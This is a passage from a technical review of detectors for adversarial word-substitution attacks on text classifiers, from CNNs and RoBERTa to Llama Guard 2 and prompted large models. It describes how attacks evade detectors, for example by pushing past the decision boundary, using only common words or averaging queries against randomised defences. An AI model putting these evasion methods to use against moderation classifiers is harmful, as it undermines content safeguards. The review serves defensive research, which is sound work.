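- FGWS recovers 71% of the accuracy that RoBERTa lost to the attacks and 73% of what the CNN lost, so there is almost no difference.

The share recovered is the fairest of the three measures because it accounts for both the starting accuracy and how far the attack lowered it. But it still compares repairs made to different sets of texts.

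### Substitutions that change the correct label

An altered text is adversarial only if its correct label stays the same. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, BAE changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen" in a positive film comment. This change makes the correct label negative, so a classifier that outputs "negative" is right, and a detector that does not flag the text is also right.

Yin and colleagues asked crowd workers to label attacked texts from SST-2 and Yelp. The workers chose the opposite of the original label much more often when the detector had missed the text. For BAE attacks on SST-2, they did so for 59.7% of missed texts and 13.6% of detected ones. For TextFooler, the shares were 36.0% and 12.9%.

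The detector caught 45.9% of the BAE texts and 67.1% of the TextFooler texts, a difference of 21 points. If the workers' judgements hold for all the texts, the attacks changed the correct label of about 39% of the BAE texts and 20% of the TextFooler texts. As a rough correction, excluding those texts would raise the detector's true positive rate to about 65% for BAE and 74% for TextFooler, and shrink the difference to 9 points. More than half of BAE's apparent advantage in avoiding detection would then come from texts that were not adversarial.

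The problem may be larger than that. In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) asked annotators whether adversarial texts were still valid, a stricter test that also considers whether the meaning has changed. Only 25.5% of the texts passed for an attack using a language model, 20.0% for a synonym attack and 31.5% for one that adds typing errors.

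The share of invalid texts could also differ between classifiers. Chen and colleagues found that texts with fewer changes are more likely to be valid, and attacks tend to need more changes to fool a pretrained classifier than a CNN. RoBERTa's test set may therefore contain more invalid texts, which a detector should let through, although none of these studies compares validity between classifiers. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring robustness separately at each degree of change. In one of their tests, a RoBERTa model's worst-case accuracy fell from 95.3% on unaltered text to 66.3% at a degree of 0.05 and 29.7% at 0.2, so attacks that change different amounts of text are hardly comparable.

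### Tuning and text length

Designers tune some detectors, such as FGWS, to each victim classifier, but not others, such as RS&V. Yin and colleagues tuned their own detector on 100 attacked validation texts per dataset and chose different settings for BERT and RoBERTa, but they ran FGWS and RDE with the settings from their original papers. A detector that transfers well after such tuning may owe some of its success to the tuning.

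The effect of text length is hard to separate from the effects of other features of a dataset. In Wang and colleagues' data, news items average 38 words, questions 32 and film reviews 227, but the datasets also have different numbers of labels (4, 10 and 2), and only the reviews are about sentiment. Short texts alone can't explain why some detectors score lower with RoBERTa on news, because the passages in SST-2 are even shorter and FGWS scored higher there with RoBERTa than with the CNN.

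### Examples close to the decision boundary

Most attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so the resulting text often lies close to the decision boundary, where the two most likely labels have similar probabilities. Yin and colleagues suspected that detectors were detecting this closeness rather than the attack itself.

They tested this with a baseline that uses only the classifier's confidence and flags a text if it is low. They also continued each attack until the wrong label had a probability of at least 90%, to match the classifier's average confidence on clean text. They call the results far-boundary examples.

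Ordinary and far-boundary attacks can make equally small changes to a text but produce different levels of confidence in the wrong label. In a news item about Spike TV's "Video Game Awards", the ordinary attack replaced "Video" with "tv", and the classifier gave the wrong label a probability of 57%. The far-boundary attack replaced "Game" with "play" instead, and the probability was 90%.

The table shows the percentage of TextFooler examples that each detector caught at a 10% false positive rate. The first number in each cell is for ordinary examples and the second is for far-boundary ones.

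| Detector | SST-2, BERT | SST-2, RoBERTa | AG's News, BERT | AG's News, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 64.0 → 31.2 | 71.0 → 55.3 | 95.2 → 82.0 | 93.5 → 30.5 |
| RDE | 62.9 → 31.9 | 73.9 → 40.5 | 96.0 → 71.9 | 90.6 → 57.0 |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 31.2 → 41.9 | 34.0 → 43.8 | 76.1 → 83.3 | 78.2 → 84.4 |
| ADDMU | 67.1 → 62.0 | 78.4 → 54.6 | 99.2 → 97.5 | 98.8 → 88.6 |

On ordinary examples, confidence alone does about as well as RDE, the density detector. Both do much worse on far-boundary examples. Perplexity detection does better on them, probably because the attack has to make more or stranger changes to reach the target. FGWS, which Yin and colleagues ran only on BERT here, hardly changes (62.9% to 61.8% on SST-2, and 83.0% to 84.8% on AG's News).

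A detector that flags texts at random with a false positive rate of 10% has a true positive rate of 10% and an F1 of 16.7%. Yin and colleagues therefore use the wrong benchmark when they describe existing detectors as worse than random guessing on far-boundary examples because their F1 falls below 50%. RDE's AUC on the far-boundary examples for BERT was still 81.5% on SST-2 and 92.5% on AG's News, well above the 50% of random guessing.

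The far-boundary attacks seem to do little extra harm to the text. Yin and colleagues had crowd workers rate how well SST-2 texts kept their meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. The texts scored 3.96 after ordinary attacks and 3.90 after far-boundary ones, though the workers rated only 50 examples per attack. Shen and colleagues measured a sharp drop in quality for TextDefense, which seems to conflict with these ratings, but they pushed the correct label's probability much further down, to 2%.

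### How ADDMU uses uncertainty

Yin and colleagues' detector, ADDMU, measures two kinds of uncertainty that can remain when the classifier's confidence is high.

Model uncertainty comes from running the same text several times while randomly switching off some of the network's units, a technique called dropout. If pᵢⱼ is the probability of label i in run j, p̄ᵢ is its average over N runs and there are C labels, then

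MU = (1/C) Σᵢ (1/N) Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − p̄ᵢ)²

Data uncertainty comes from masking random words instead. If y is the predicted label for the original text and x₁, …, x_M are M masked copies, then

DU = (1/M) Σⱼ (1 − p_y(xⱼ))

For BERT, ADDMU measures model uncertainty with 10 dropout runs and data uncertainty with, on most datasets, 100 masked copies of the input. It converts each measure into the share of clean texts with at least as much uncertainty, then multiplies the two shares. For example, if the shares are 5% for model uncertainty and 2% for data uncertainty, the product is 0.001. If the two measures were independent, less than 1% of clean texts would have a product that low.

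Yin and colleagues conclude that far-boundary attacks barely affect ADDMU. Their results for BERT on SST-2 and AG's News fit this conclusion, but ADDMU's true positive rate fell by 24 points with RoBERTa on SST-2.

Even two pretrained models of similar design can respond differently to the same detection procedure. Yin and colleagues averaged RDE's density score over randomly masked copies of each text. For far-boundary examples on AG's News, this raised the true positive rate from 71.9% to 90.8% with BERT but lowered it from 57.0% to 48.1% with RoBERTa. On ordinary examples, the rate with RoBERTa fell from 90.6% to 61.7%. Yin and colleagues do not explain why the two models differ.

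### Do attacks carry some classifiers further than others?

A classifier's confidence in the wrong label when an ordinary attack ends depends on how much the last word replacement changes the output. Suppose a classifier with two labels has almost equal logits before that replacement. The wrong label gets a probability of about 73% if the replacement moves the logits apart by 1, and 98% if it moves them apart by 4. A classifier that reacts strongly to single words will therefore have more adversarial examples far from the decision boundary.

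This can happen to RoBERTa without any special effort by the attacker. In an example from Mozes and colleagues, the genetic attack changed "first good then bothersome" to "first good then galling", and RoBERTa's label changed from negative to positive with 88.7% confidence. In other successful attacks in their paper, RoBERTa's confidence in the wrong label was as low as 53.5%.

Detection by confidence alone seems to work about equally well for BERT and RoBERTa. Its AUC on ordinary TextFooler examples was 88.0% for BERT and 89.8% for RoBERTa on SST-2, and 97.5% for BERT and 97.2% for RoBERTa on AG's News. None of these studies reports the same measurement for a CNN.

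Whether RDE has a higher true positive rate on BERT or RoBERTa depends on the dataset, and the size of the difference depends on where the attack stops. On AG's News, the rate is 5 points lower for RoBERTa than for BERT on ordinary adversarial examples. It is 15 points lower on far-boundary examples, where the attacks push both classifiers to the same minimum confidence. On SST-2, the rate is higher for RoBERTa in both cases.

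### A small recurrent network as victim

Yin and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on SST-2 with a one-layer bidirectional LSTM. The table compares F1 scores, in per cent, for ordinary TextFooler examples.

| Detector | Two-way LSTM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | 75.8 | 44.2 | 47.2 |
| FGWS | 86.2 | 72.8 | not tested |
| RDE | 15.6 | 72.8 | 80.4 |
| ADDMU | 93.7 | 75.8 | 83.9 |

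Perplexity serves as a control because it is computed without querying the victim classifier. Its score is about 30 points higher for the LSTM, and this gap can only come from the test texts. The FGWS score is also higher for the LSTM, but by just 13 points, so the difference in texts might account for that whole gap. It is unclear why the LSTM's examples are easier to recognise. An attack usually needs fewer changes to fool a small classifier, so one would expect the LSTM's examples to be harder to recognise.

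RDE works well on BERT and RoBERTa but does no better than random flagging on the small network, which is the reverse of what one might expect, even though the small network's texts seem easier to detect. The result is similar on far-boundary examples, where its F1 is 24.0%. One possible reason is that RDE's settings, which Yoo and colleagues chose for vectors of 768 numbers, don't suit a much smaller network. One network on one dataset can't establish a general rule, but it shows that a detector's performance can depend heavily on the victim model without being worse on large models.

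### Attackers who know about the detector

All the scores so far come from static attacks, except those for far-boundary attacks, which exploit a general weakness of detectors without querying any particular one. Wang and colleagues ran their adaptive test only against the CNN on AG's News. They left out DISP because running its two BERT models at every step would have taken too long.

| Attack | FGWS, static | FGWS, adaptive | RS&V, static | RS&V, adaptive |
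|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 76.2 | 48.3 | 84.1 | 83.3 |
| PWWS | 75.8 | 45.4 | 85.1 | 81.4 |
| PSO | 76.2 | 42.7 | 86.8 | 84.8 |
| TextFooler | 77.5 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 85.0 |
| HLA | 80.0 | 50.9 | 88.1 | 89.4 |

These are accuracies in per cent after the detector's corrections. Without a detector, the CNN averaged 36.8%. FGWS added 40.3 points to that under static attack but only 10.8 under adaptive attack. RS&V lost just 1.2 points on average. (The undefended accuracy under TextFooler is 24.8% in one of the paper's tables and 34.8% in another. The published average fits the lower value.)

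Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker can avoid FGWS by using only common words. RS&V is harder to avoid because it draws new random synonyms at every query, which makes its feedback inconsistent. However, the HLA attack did slightly less damage when it could query RS&V than when it ignored the detector. An attacker who used the extra information well should do at least as well as one who ignored it. This suggests that the adaptive attacks were not designed to handle randomness, which an attacker could do by, for example, repeating each query and averaging the answers. The test may therefore overstate how robust RS&V is.

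The result for FGWS may not carry over to RoBERTa unchanged. When Mozes and colleagues restricted attacks to substitutes as common as the original words, the attacks succeeded much less often because they had fewer candidates. RoBERTa is already harder to fool than a CNN, so this restriction might make attacks on it fail even more often. FGWS would then keep more of its benefit on RoBERTa, but no one has tested this directly.

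The nearest evidence for RoBERTa comes from Yoo and colleagues, who ran an attack to 90% confidence to represent an attacker with some knowledge of the detector. The attack lowered RDE's AUC on IMDb by less than 6 points, but there is no matching result for a CNN.

Later papers make different assumptions about the attacker. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) considers an attacker who can get probabilities from both the classifier and the detector. For RTD-Guard (2026), Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker queries only the classifier. They base its design partly on the idea that attacks often end just beyond the decision boundary.

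### False alarms when attacks are rare

*RedHerring Attack* describes a website that automatically checks its users' posts and sends any post flagged by the detector to a human moderator. The moderator's workload depends on how common attacks are, which a balanced test set conceals. If a share π of all inputs is adversarial, the share of alarms that are correct is

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

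For PWWS attacks on RoBERTa with IMDb reviews, FGWS has a TPR of 76.4% and an FPR of 9.3%, so 89% of its alarms in a balanced test are correct. If only one input in 1,000 were adversarial, 100,000 inputs would include 100 adversarial ones, and the detector would flag about 76 of them along with about 9,291 of the 99,900 clean inputs. Only 0.8% of its alarms would be correct, and a moderator would read roughly 120 flagged posts to find one attack.

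A stricter threshold raises the share of alarms that are correct, but not by enough. Mozes and colleagues' highest detection rate for RoBERTa, at false-positive rate (FPR) limits of 1% to 5%, was 90.0%. If one text in 1,000 is adversarial, only 8% of FGWS's alarms would be correct even if it reached that detection rate with an FPR of 1%. For half of the alarms to be correct at a true-positive rate of 76.4%, the FPR would have to fall below 0.08%. Test sets of a few hundred or a few thousand clean texts are too small to measure such a low rate well.

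If attackers submit the same number of altered texts to a small classifier and to RoBERTa, fewer will fool RoBERTa. A larger share of the alarms will then be false for RoBERTa, even if the detector's true and false positive rates are the same for both classifiers.

### An experiment that changes one thing at a time

The CNN and RoBERTa in Mozes and colleagues' study differed in tokenisation, architecture, size and pretraining. They were also trained at very different learning rates, the CNN for 20 passes through the data and RoBERTa for 10. Three narrower comparisons would distinguish between the main explanations.

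| Possible cause | Classifiers to compare | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer | Two transformers trained from scratch, one on whole words and one on subword tokens | Number and type of layers, labelled texts |
| Pretraining | RoBERTa base with its pretrained weights, and the same network starting from random weights | Tokeniser, architecture, size, labelled texts |
| Size | RoBERTa base and RoBERTa large | Tokeniser, type of architecture, labelled texts |

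Chen and colleagues attacked both sizes of RoBERTa, but they measured the classifiers' robustness, not how well detectors performed. In the pretraining comparison, the pretrained network would probably be more accurate, which could itself affect detection. Fine-tuning it on fewer labelled texts, so that both networks are equally accurate, would show whether detection still differs.

Each comparison would follow the same procedure:

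1. Train both classifiers from several random starts, and select texts that all the copies label correctly.
2. Attack every copy with the same synonym lists and the same limit on the share of words changed.
3. Continue each attack until the wrong label reaches a set probability, such as 90%.
4. Keep the texts for which the attack succeeds on both classifiers, and ask annotators to remove any whose correct label has changed. Use the unaltered originals as the clean set.
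5. Tune the detector on the same number of validation texts for each classifier, and set its threshold for an FPR of 1%. Then repeat the test with a detector tuned on only one of the two.

Running a perplexity detector on both sets of adversarial examples provides a control. If its scores differ between the sets, the texts still differ in how natural they are, and the other detectors' scores may differ for the same reason. Keeping only texts on which both attacks succeed limits the results to inputs on which the stronger classifier is weak.

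The experiment would need many examples, because even with 500 independent examples per classifier and a TPR near 80%, the margin of error on the difference in TPR is about 5 points. Using the same original texts for both classifiers should reduce that margin. Generating the examples is slow, and Yoo and colleagues needed up to 44 hours to produce 5,000 for IMDb with TF-adj. Their published examples would save some of this work, but most come from ordinary attacks, so a test at equal confidence would require new ones.

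## Detection for classifiers larger than RoBERTa

RoBERTa-base has 125 million parameters and RoBERTa-large has 355 million, which is small by the standards of 2026. A developer can now classify text with a generative language model, which has billions of parameters and generates text by predicting one token at a time.

A developer can turn a large language model into a classifier much as they would RoBERTa, by replacing the last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with a small layer that scores the labels, and then fine-tuning the model on labelled texts. The developer can also keep the last layer and fine-tune the model to write the label as a word, such as "positive". A prompted classifier needs no further training, because an instruction describes the task and the model writes its answer.

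Most generative models are decoder-only, so each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Changing a word therefore affects only that position and later ones, as in a one-way LSTM. Several detectors read the vector at the start of the text in BERT, but in a decoder-only model that vector contains no information about the words that follow. These detectors would have to read the vector at the last token instead.

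### What each detector needs from the victim

A developer who runs the model on their own machines can use any detector. With a hosted model, the choice depends on what the service returns.

| Needed from the victim | Detectors | Available from a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | GPT-2 perplexity | Yes |
| Predicted labels | DISP, VoteTRANS, MLMD, MDRE | Yes |
| Probabilities or logits | FGWS, RS&V, WDR, TextDefense, RTD-Guard | Only if the service returns them |
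| Gradients | GradMask, GradMLMD, GPS | Usually not |
| Internal vectors, attention heads or dropout | RDE, LID, AdvNet, ADDMU | Usually not |

Published work makes different assumptions about the third row. Zhu and colleagues designed RTD-Guard for a service that keeps its parameters private but returns confidence scores. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, study attackers who receive only the label.

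If the service returns log-probabilities for the label words, most of the methods in the third row work with little change. For a film review, the confidence in "positive" is the probability of "positive" divided by the sum of the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". WDR uses the difference between two logits, which equals the difference between the two log-probabilities.

If the service returns only text, a developer can estimate the model's confidence by sending the same input many times with random sampling switched on. With 100 answers, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points, which is accurate enough to detect most of the shifts of more than 30 points that RTD-Guard looks for. However, this takes 200 calls instead of two.

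Random sampling is also a problem for detectors that compare labels. If a model answers "toxic" with 90% probability, two calls on the same text return different labels 18% of the time. A developer using such a detector should therefore make the service always return its most likely answer.

Prompted classifiers also lack a labelled training set, so a developer would have to count words for FGWS in another collection of texts and find clean examples of each label for density detectors.

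Longer vectors make density estimates harder too. Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters use vectors of 4,096 numbers, and a covariance matrix of that size has about 8.4 million distinct entries, compared with 295,296 for RoBERTa base. With the 8,000 training texts that Yoo and colleagues used, a task with two equally common labels would have 4,000 texts per label. This is fewer than the 4,096 dimensions, so the matrix would have no inverse and the plain Gaussian score would be undefined. RDE avoids this problem by reducing the vectors to 100 numbers first.

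Most generative models have no mask token. A developer could delete the suspicious words instead, which worked almost as well for RTD-Guard on BERT, but deletion could affect a generative model differently.

### How many calls a 200-word text requires

For a 200-word input, WDR needs 201 classifier calls, RS&V needs 26 and RTD-Guard needs two, each including one call for the original text. VoteTRANS needs the most because its calls grow with the number of words multiplied by the number of replacements tried for each. With ten replacements per word, it would make about 2,000 calls.

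Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, use a standard approximation for the computation in one call:

operations ≈ 2 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For the same text, a model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 64 times as much computation as RoBERTa base. The table applies this to each method, leaving out the instruction and the written answer.

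| Method | Calls | Computation with an 8-billion-parameter victim, in RoBERTa base calls |
|---|---|---|
| Classification without a detector | 1 | 64 |
| Masking with two queries (RTD-Guard) | 2 | 128 |
| Substitution with 25 votes (RS&V) | 26 | 1,664 |
| Word removal (WDR) | 201 | 12,864 |

RTD-Guard also runs its own discriminator, which adds about as much computation as three calls to RoBERTa base. Two calls to the large model take less computation than the 201 calls needed to remove each word in turn when RoBERTa base is the victim.

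When the detector removes a word, a decoder-only model, unlike RoBERTa, can reuse the vectors for the words before it, because they stay the same, and recompute only the rest. On average, half of the text lies after the removed word, so the 200 extra calls take about as much computation as 100 full ones. A developer using a hosted model benefits only if the service stores these vectors and charges less for reusing them.

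The number of calls matters more for the defender than for the attacker, because the defender has to check every input. TextFooler made about 1,134 queries per film review when it attacked BERT. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, WDR makes 200,000 extra calls for each attack, about 176 times as many as TextFooler. RTD-Guard makes 1,000 extra calls, which is close to TextFooler's number.

### Does size make a classifier harder to fool?

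Detection would matter less if attacks on larger classifiers rarely succeeded. Howe and colleagues tested attacks on two families of generative models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They gave each model a classification layer and fine-tuned the model on 20,000 examples per task. Their attacks add 10 or 25 tokens to the text instead of replacing words, so the results are only indirect evidence about word substitution.

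On IMDb reviews, a gradient-guided attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam emails, it fooled the 6.7-billion-parameter model more often than the 124-million-parameter one. When the task was to pick the longer of two words, size made no difference. The Qwen2.5 models differed less from each other, perhaps partly because their sizes span a narrower range.

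Attacks succeeded steadily more often as the attacker used more computation. An attack that used a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining computation succeeded about half the time on the spam task. All Pythia models were pretrained on about 300 billion tokens, which takes about 6 × N × 300 billion operations for a model with N parameters. A millionth of that equals about 3,000 calls on a 300-token email, whatever the model's size. Attacking a larger model therefore takes more computation, but each call by the detector also takes more, in the same proportion.

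Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. On several tasks, five rounds reduced attack success from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach the same robustness. At every size, if the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, an attacker could offset this with less than twice the attack computation. Howe and colleagues note that the attacker's advantage shrinks as models grow, and that defenders might gain the advantage if the trend continues.

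BEAST, an attack that adds text built from tokens proposed by a language model, got past a perplexity filter on a random sample of texts. A perplexity filter can therefore miss added text even when it is unrelated to the rest of the input.

### Word substitution on models with billions of parameters

*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used a word-replacement attack that follows the gradient to choose influential words, then looks for similar words that push the text's vector in the same direction. The attacked models, OPT, Llama and T5, were fine-tuned to write the label as a word. OPT and Llama are decoder-only, while T5 has one set of layers that reads the text and another that writes the answer. The table gives attack success in per cent.

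| Victim | Parameters | IMDb | SST-2 | AG's News | DBpedia (topics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 60 million | 84.9 | 73.0 | 58.1 | 59.5 |
| | 770 million | 83.1 | 94.0 | 29.0 | 24.6 |
| | 3 billion | 64.4 | 84.4 | 21.0 | 13.2 |
| OPT | 125 million | 23.0 | 15.9 | 25.9 | 27.9 |
| | 1.3 billion | 18.6 | 12.9 | 28.3 | 28.0 |
| | 13 billion | 15.0 | 18.5 | 18.1 | 20.2 |
| Llama | 7 billion | 13.5 | 15.3 | 21.6 | 23.3 |
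| | 13 billion | 13.0 | 15.7 | 17.7 | 26.6 |

Larger models are usually harder to fool, but SST-2 is an exception for both T5 and OPT. On film reviews, model family matters far more than size, since the smallest OPT model is much harder to fool than the 3-billion-parameter T5. Yang and colleagues conclude that decoder-only models are more robust. But the attack changed 7% to 14% of the words on IMDb for T5, compared with 3% to 7% for OPT, and these larger changes may explain why T5 was easier to fool.

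The table leaves out T5 with 11 billion parameters because its published results conflict. The attack success rate against it on IMDb is reported as 66.0% in one place and 47.5% in another, which lists 66.0% for a different version of the model.

Attack success also depends on whether the model scores the labels or writes them as text. When Yang and colleagues gave OPT a layer that scores the labels instead of having it write them, attack success on IMDb rose for five of the six model sizes, from 23.0% to 31.5% for the smallest and from 15.0% to 16.4% for the largest. Detection scores for the two versions of the same pretrained model may therefore be measured on different sets of adversarial examples.

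Some of the altered texts would be easy to recognise. In a restaurant review, the attack changed "messed up 2 orders" to "eventhough up 2 orders". A detector that looks for odd words should do well on such examples whatever the size of the attacked classifier, so we would learn little about large models from a good score on them.

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) used TextFooler and A2T on ten models with 110 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The models were trained to recognise hate speech, political bias or gender bias. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model directly on 600 texts from the target task, and trained another copy on 12,000 texts from a related task before fine-tuning it on the target task.

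The extra fine-tuning usually made the attacks more successful. Their average success rate over the three tasks rose from 41.5% to 49.0% for RoBERTa base and from 40.6% to 44.7% for RoBERTa large. For GPT-2, it rose from 43.9% to 48.8% in the smallest version but only from 44.2% to 44.8% in the version with 762 million parameters. Turbal and colleagues conclude that larger models lose less robustness from the extra fine-tuning.

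A model can lose less robustness than others and still be easier to attack. Without the extra fine-tuning, attacks succeeded on average 49.5% to 55.9% of the time against the three models with over a billion parameters, more often than against any of the seven smaller ones. The three largest models also differed in training, because Turbal and colleagues adapted them with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed. They also write that attack success fell as BERT got larger, but the averages in their results rise from 46.5% to 49.2%.

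### A moderation model and prompted classifiers

Llama Guard 2 is a generative model with 8 billion parameters that labels text by writing "safe" or "unsafe". In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) attacked it with token substitutions on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. When the attack had access to the model's gradients, it succeeded on 1,609 of 2,000 texts (80.5%). That count may include texts that the model misclassified before any tokens were substituted, because its accuracy on a sample of unaltered texts was 69.2%.

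Adversarial examples made for BERT and RoBERTa rarely fooled Llama Guard 2. On ToxiGen, 14.6% of those made for BERT and 8.3% of those made for RoBERTa did. The shares rose to 42.2% and 30.8% among toxic texts, which an attacker would most want to pass off as safe. A developer therefore can't assume that a large moderation model will resist examples made for a small one.

Sultana and colleagues attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B when the models were prompted to detect spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false news. Their attacks use a language model to rewrite the text while trying to keep its meaning, and need only the label that the classifier returns. The stronger of the two versions succeeded on about half to all of the texts, depending on the task and the model. An earlier method that made small edits without guidance from a language model succeeded on at most about 1%.

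Unlike TextFooler, the earlier method did not search for damaging words, so the comparison doesn't show that word substitution fails on prompted models. The success rates may also be too high, because language models judged whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. Sultana and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B gave high similarity scores to many rewrites that kept only fragments of the original.

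Attacks that rewrite the text instead of replacing individual words would be harder for many detectors to catch. A rewritten text has no last replacement that a detector could undo to restore the correct label, and its wording may be fluent throughout. Removing or swapping a few words might still change the label if the text lies close to the decision boundary, but the attack doesn't guarantee that the label will change.

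### Detection tests on generative victims

A limited search of preprints in late 2026 found no test of a word-substitution detector with a generative model as the victim. The tests of RTD-Guard, one of the most recent detectors, cover only BERT. Sultana and colleagues did try three existing defences, but against their own rewriting attacks. Research on guarantees has a similar gap. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* describes certified robustness as comparatively underexplored for large generative models.

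Furniturewala and Zubiaga switched off each of Llama Guard 2's 1,024 attention heads in turn and measured how this affected its predictions on 1,000 adversarial examples. They found that switching off one head in the second layer raised accuracy on these examples from 3.3% to 40.6%. They suggest monitoring such heads to detect attacks while the model is in use, but leave this to future work.

A simple version would run the model twice, once with the head switched off, and flag a text if the label changes. It would catch at least 37% of these examples, since switching off the head raised accuracy by that much and each corrected answer is a changed label. Its false positive rate is unknown, because Furniturewala and Zubiaga did not measure how switching off the head affects Llama Guard 2 on clean text.

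The gain in accuracy is also weaker evidence of a repair than it looks, because the examples were selected for having fooled the model, and random answers on a two-label task would score about 50%. In BERT and RoBERTa, the head that mattered most for attacks on human-written comments also mattered most for clean comments. In Llama Guard 2, the ten most important heads for clean text did not overlap with the ten most vulnerable heads, which makes a low false positive rate more plausible there. Developers need the model's weights to use this method, so they could use it on Llama Guard 2 but not on a model available only through a hosted service.
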